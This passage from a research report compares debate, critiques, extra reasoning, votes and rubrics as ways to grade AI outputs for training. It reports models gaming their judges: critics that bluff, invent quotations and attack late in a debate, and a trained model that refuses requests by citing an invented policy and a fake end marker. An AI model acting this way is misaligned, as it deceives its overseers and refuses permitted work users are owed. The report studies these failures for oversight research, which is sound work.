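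| Solutions written | 16 | 9 |
| Critiques written | 0 | 16 |
| Judge votes | 128 | 128 |
| Total calls | 144 | 153 |

The total number of calls rises by only 6%, but half as many responses train the proposer, so each takes about 19 calls instead of nine. The larger model also writes 25 responses instead of 16. The critiques take more computation than their length suggests, because the critic reasons privately before writing its 50 to 150 words.

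Training both roles together also required cutting the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and debate needed more steps to reach its peak. If the lower rate alone quadrupled the number of steps, the run would take more than four times as many calls as RLAIF and more than six times as many responses from the larger model. Using a separate model for each role would keep the roles from interfering with each other's learning but double the memory needed.

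This overhead ends with training, because Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer when the model is in use. Each answer then takes as much computation as it would after RLAIF. Extending the RLAIF run to use the same computation as debate training would have made the model worse, since its accuracy was already falling.

### Critics that fool the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and gave similar peak accuracy. The critic lost a fixed amount of reward for each word over the limit.

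A word limit also restricts honest criticism. In the clinic report, a critic might need more than 150 words to explain which records the script deleted, why their attendance fields were blank and how the deletions changed the result. But Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

Even with a limit, the critics were not especially honest. They learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Instructing them to confirm correct work did not change this.

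Dishonest critics are acceptable in this design as long as the proposer's answers improve. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a case regardless of guilt. But the verdicts may be unsuitable for other purposes, such as deciding whether a finished model is accurate enough to release, because every rejected correct answer counts as an error there.

A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that persuading the judge is harder than finding the truth. They froze the proposer and trained the critic with known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard to change.

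Making the judge weaker gave the critic more influence. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to under 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Both MCC and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal from the proposer, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither.

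Adding a rebuttal let the weakened judge train a proposer almost as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with only a critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge. A developer could therefore add a rebuttal to compensate for a cheaper judge, but would waste money if the judge already coped with a single critique. The rebuttals were as heated as the critiques, with bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic.

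### More accurate answers from a less accurate judge

A concurrent experiment in 2026 seemed to find the opposite. According to Kenton and colleagues, reinforcement learning on debates made the proposer more accurate while reward hacking got worse. The debater was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracy reached by training on the judge's verdict alone and that reached by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The accuracy curves came from a single random seed.

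The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps with the longer debates, mainly because it rejected correct solutions more often. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong language, whether or not it was right. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed at first that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this behaviour but didn't stop it.

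Both results are possible because the critic's attacks mostly produced false negatives. The proposer still learns if correct solutions survive the attacks more often than wrong ones do. The training method also compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so if the judge becomes equally harsh towards all eight, the average falls too and the harshness cancels out. But if the critic wins every debate, all eight attempts get the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from them. That may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

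Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and models. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and judging the solutions was too easy. They think this led the other researchers to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used problems that left room to improve at both solving and criticizing. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters.

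The word limits and the judges are at least as plausible an explanation. A critic with 768 tokens has much more room for rhetoric than one with 100 words, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model. The experiment with the weakened Gemini judge showed that a poor judge alone can encourage bluffing. No run has yet changed only one of these factors between the two designs. Carro and colleagues describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

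The Qwen experiment was also inexpensive. Its researchers estimated the cost, excluding the judge, at about $250 for 100 steps of 512 debates each, or half a cent per debate.

### Fifty thousand debates about one question

Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict the effects of training without doing any. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique:

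50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 50 × 20 = 52,550 calls

That accounts for the roughly 52,500 debater calls per question, which cost about $500 at batch prices. Judging cost only about $3 because the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, was a smaller open-weight model and wrote a single word. Arcadia Alignment used the probability the judge gave to "yes" as the score.

The $503 covers 50,000 complete debates, each with its own verdict, at about one cent per debate. Divided among the 50 solutions that the verdicts help to rank, it comes to about $10 per solution. A developer who already has a solution and wants one critique, one rebuttal and one verdict would pay about two cents at the same average price.

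The tree is so large so that researchers can calculate the effects of many amounts of optimization without making new calls. They imitate a trained critic by favouring the critiques that lower the judge's score most, and a trained proposer by favouring the solutions that keep the highest scores against those critiques. They then check how often the favoured solution is correct. The main tests used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Sonnet had solved each question in at most 60% of its attempts.

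On programming tasks, choosing the solution the judge scored highest raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions, a small-scale version of the decline under RLAIF. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

Optimizing the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using typical critiques across the three kinds of task. Arcadia Alignment treats this as inconclusive, because the method can't detect small gains and the proposer may not have faced enough pressure to need a stronger critic. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, by working out a specific input on which the program failed. On one other question, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and optimizing the critic made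 the result worse.

A follow-up analysis showed that the "typical" critic also required extra computation, because its score for a solution was an average over many critiques. This averaging accounted for most of the improvement from additional samples. Choosing the harshest critique made little difference except in programming debates with rebuttals. A developer who generates only one critique per solution may therefore get a noisier reward than these results suggest.

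Extra rounds also give the judge more text from a strong model before the final decision, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether more thinking by the proposer would work as well. They gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still produced more accurate answers on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on Lean proofs. Writing a valid proof seems to depend on a long chain of reasoning by the proposer, which a critic's objections can't adequately replace. For such tasks, a developer would do better to give the proposer more thinking tokens than to use them on debate.

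The critics may have been weaker than necessary because Arcadia Alignment, to save money, did not let the debaters reason privately. Without private reasoning, a critic often raised several false objections before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Letting the judge reason before answering improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise made little difference.

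The null result for optimized critics conflicts with a result from the Gemini runs, where frozen critics did no better than RLAIF in preliminary experiments, and sometimes worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore called training the critic essential. One possible reason for the conflict is that the tree treats each question separately. It can select an answer that happens to mislead the judge, but the proposer doesn't learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that keeps learning might adapt to such a trick, while a frozen one would not. Testing this explanation would take full training runs with both kinds of critic and the same judge. Those runs would also show whether half of the training responses need to go to the critic.

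### Training a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate was designed for arguments whose flaws neither side can easily find. In theory, the prover's reward should also indicate when training is failing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover's expected reward falls below a known threshold if the models can't break an answer into stable subclaims that they know how to assess. Under RLAIF, the reward instead keeps rising while accuracy declines.

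In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train both the prover and the estimator. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about the QuALITY stories. As in the theory, the prover split claims and the estimator gave probabilities, but larger models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

The models learned very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate, the subclaims did not follow from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

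Guan and Hou argue that this exposes a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can find. Their evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. The trees were shallow, the final checks were noisy, and the models were far weaker than those in the Gemini runs. The prover was also updated only once every five iterations, so it had only 20 updates in a 100-iteration run. Runs with a prover that can't write relevant subclaims don't test whether the protocol stops it from hiding flaws in them.

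The computing required makes a better test difficult for a small team. Training the 8-billion-parameter models for 120 iterations took four days and about 200 gigabytes of GPU memory. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims with dependable answers, and starting the contest with the prover only once the estimator's probabilities are accurate. The first stage would then be ordinary supervised learning, but someone would have to label the subclaims.

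## Spending the same effort on the direct grader

Labeling with a critique takes one more model call than direct grading, and labeling with a debate takes several more. A developer could instead use that compute for longer reasoning or extra votes from the base grader, or spend the money on a larger judge, a written rubric or an expert's time.

### Longer reasoning

Most current models can reason privately before giving a verdict, and developers can often set how much they do. Three studies measured how this reasoning affects their grading. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to score answers with short, medium or long reasoning. *PlaylistEval* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to judge very long videos, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026)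 used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade 200 proofs.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tokens written per verdict | Cost of the whole test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Low | 43 | Not given | 79.9 |
| | Medium | 200 | Not given | 86.0 |
| | High | 982 | Not given | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 364 | $8.26 | 51.7% |
| | Low | 1,035 | $8.79 | 59.2% |
| | High | 1,948 | $9.50 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 2,400 | $7.07 | 84.0% |
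| | High | 10,400 | $28.61 | 84.0% |

The Qwen results measure agreement with a stronger judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The other results measure accuracy or agreement with reference verdicts.

A little reasoning helped the two smaller judges a great deal. It added little to the video judge's bill, most of which came from reading prompts of 84,000 tokens each. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro four times as much reasoning quadrupled the cost and changed ten verdicts, five for the better and five for the worse. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, graded proofs, its agreement rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest.

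Reasoning can also help a judge notice what is missing, which is the problem in the clinic report. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on clinical notes with omissions. With one prompt, high reasoning effort raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669. With the best hand-written prompt, judges scored 0.635 without reasoning, and adding reasoning barely improved the score, so a developer should improve the prompt before paying for longer reasoning.

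### More votes

Gains shrink as votes are added. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write its own grading principles. Its average score on several benchmarks was 67.9 with one vote, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using a second model to discard the less reliable half of the votes raised the 32-vote score to 72.8. On one benchmark, 32 unfiltered votes matched a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model. The larger model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the 32 votes take roughly 23 times as much computation per token.

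In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the successful one of two attempts at a computer task. Sixteen evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. An ordinary judge, which states a single score, gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues removed these ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. One such evaluation was cheaper than sixteen ordinary ones and just as accurate.

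Voting can also make labels worse. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per label instead of using the single most probable one, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspected that random sampling produced poorer explanations. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best single judge agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time, while a vote of three different judges agreed 69.2% of the time. However, 100 samples are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

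Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much error repeated judging can remove. Let p be the probability that a judge ranks a particular wrong answer above a particular correct one. They split it into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias, and the second is variance, which disappears when the judge ranks the pair the same way every time. More judging reduced the variance, but bias soon stopped falling. As spending grows, bias would make up an estimated 91% to 99% of the remaining error. This fits the earlier calculation that votes cannot remove shared errors.

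They also found that scoring answers to the same problem in random groups of four, with one call per group, matched or beat the best accuracy of the strongest alternative at 17% to 42% lower cost. Reinforcement learning often samples eight answers per problem, so a developer could score them in two calls instead of eight. Across six tests, though, the selected answers were correct 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than a perfect judge's choices would have been. A preliminary experiment suggested that using a different model as judge can reduce the bias.

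### Larger judges and written rubrics

A larger judge can make different errors, but size doesn't guarantee different errors. Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit of a critique by replacing a Qwen judge with a larger one. But in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), going from 12 to 72 billion parameters changed accuracy on causal reasoning by only 2.6 points, and the larger judge did no better than choosing the most common answer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that gains levelled off with size among GPT-5.6 models judging computer-use agents. A smaller model often beat a larger one, at a lower price, when it did more reasoning.

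A rubric is a list of conditions that a good answer must meet. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judges wrote and with a rubric people wrote. The test used 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen because the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident, or because the final answer hid faulty reasoning.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
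|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |

One task asked for code to convert every SQL database query into another query language. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, so the judge rejected an honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

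More computation did not fix poor rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. More human effort helped, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two human-written conditions to 85.3% with eight.

These gains are probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary outputs, because the pairs were chosen to mislead judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found that a judge's own rubrics lowered its score on general benchmarks from 87.0 to 78.5. Agreement among judges also doesn't prove that a rubric is good. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), automatically clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

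Human-written rubrics add little to the cost of each label when they are reused across many answers. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately draft each rubric and a senior reviewer merge the drafts. If each of the three spent ten minutes at $35 an hour, a rubric would cost $17.50, more than the $11.67 for a person to grade the clinic report directly. But the same rubric serves every answer to the task, so over 64 answers it would add 27 cents to each label. For the clinic task, an experienced analyst might include "accounts for missing records" before seeing any report, and every later grading would check for it.

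### The price of a human and an AI label

In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared a $0.67 human label with a $0.06 AI label. They based the human price on Google Cloud's charge of about 11 cents per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. If human prices had stayed the same, a human label would cost about 150 times as much as an AI label at current Sonnet prices, up from 11 times.

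Harder tasks cost more for both models and people. Grading each proof with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 3.5 cents at the default setting and 14.3 cents with high reasoning. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each researched question, 500 times the lower price. An expert's time is therefore easier to justify for a rubric or a sample of test labels than for every label in a training run.

### Training against a judge that reasons

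Small improvements in labels can produce a better trained model. Lee and colleagues raised their AI labels' agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0% by using a more detailed prompt and having the labeler reason. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of the model trained on the original labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that agreement can also be a poor guide. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge to train smaller judges, which scored answers to open-ended instructions from 0 to 9. They also used it to test the models later trained on the smaller judges' scores.

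| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Became very high |
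| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Became very high |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With copied reasoning, the trained models' gold-standard scores rose slowly at first, then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

One of them, a Llama 3.1 8B model, did this by refusing the request, citing a platform policy, and writing a false end-of-response marker. It then praised its own refusal and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target it, but the judge still didn't detect it.

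The same model fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. In creative writing it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen models trained against reasoning judges did less well on the benchmark.

The reasoning judges may therefore have been no harder to fool. They had learned to reason like the gold standard, so the same tricks may have worked on both. Scoring the outputs with a different judge, or having people read a sample of them, would be a better test.

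Training such a judge took about 164,000 answers, each with the gold standard's score and reasoning. Two or three passes over this data took 10 hours each on eight A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs, for a total of roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. Using the judge took more compute than training it. Each 120-hour training run needed 32 GPUs for the model and another 32 for the judge, so judging took 3,840 GPU-hours per run. Comparing answers in pairs would have made training about six times as long.

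### How quickly a model fools its judge

Judge hacking might depend on the judge's ability, or on how far that ability exceeds the trained model's. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations in 12 pairings of small models on school mathematics. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning. The table covers five judges that graded answers from the smaller trained model (0.5 billion parameters). AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

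| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps until 30% fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 |

"30% fooled" means the judge accepted 30% of the kind of wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Judges with a higher AUC ended up less fooled (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings). Model family mattered too, since three judges of similar size ended up fooled to very different degrees.

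The gap in ability between judge and trained model poorly explained how quickly the model learned to fool the judge. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over a 1.5B model, yet training fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, so Wang's results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the trained model, which is the situation debate is meant for.

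A better judge limited the damage but did not make the reward useful. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any pairing. Rewards based on the true answers raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave no clear gain for the 0.5B model.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would use the same judge and material for direct and assisted grading, and allow each the same total tokens or human minutes. It would also report accuracy on the cases that the base grader gets wrong, with a second round of direct grading on those cases as a control. If a judge errs at random 30% of the time, asking it again corrects 70% of its errors. Without the control, a test on only those errors would make these corrections look like an effect of the critique.

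The studies above don't meet all these conditions, but their error rates allow a rough comparison. The last column shows the number of corrected errors minus the number of new ones.

| Change to the grading | Extra cost | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal to low reasoning | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, minimal to highest reasoning | Not given | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default to high reasoning | 305% | 0% |
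| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1 to 16 evaluations | About 1,500% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 with its own rubric | Writing and reading the rubric | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 with a human rubric | Expert time for each task | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-35B on code, with one critique | About 33% | 48% |

The rows can't be ranked exactly because the tasks differ. Human rubrics and critiques give the judge outside knowledge, unlike repeated votes. Reasoning is the strongest alternative that needs no outside help, but mainly for judges that previously did little reasoning.

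Spending the same amount on the direct grader buys fewer extra votes than you would expect from the number of calls. At the prices Elasky and colleagues reported, one Qwen critique costs only a third as much as a direct grade, so the fair alternative is to let the direct grader reason slightly longer. Only their full debates cost enough to pay for two or more extra votes.

One earlier control gave the extra effort to a second consultant, and another gave it to the proposer. The missing experiment would give it to the judge, so human judges would spend the time on the sources instead of on a debate. To test training labels, it would also have to train a model on each set of verdicts, because judges with similar agreement scores produced very different models in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues.
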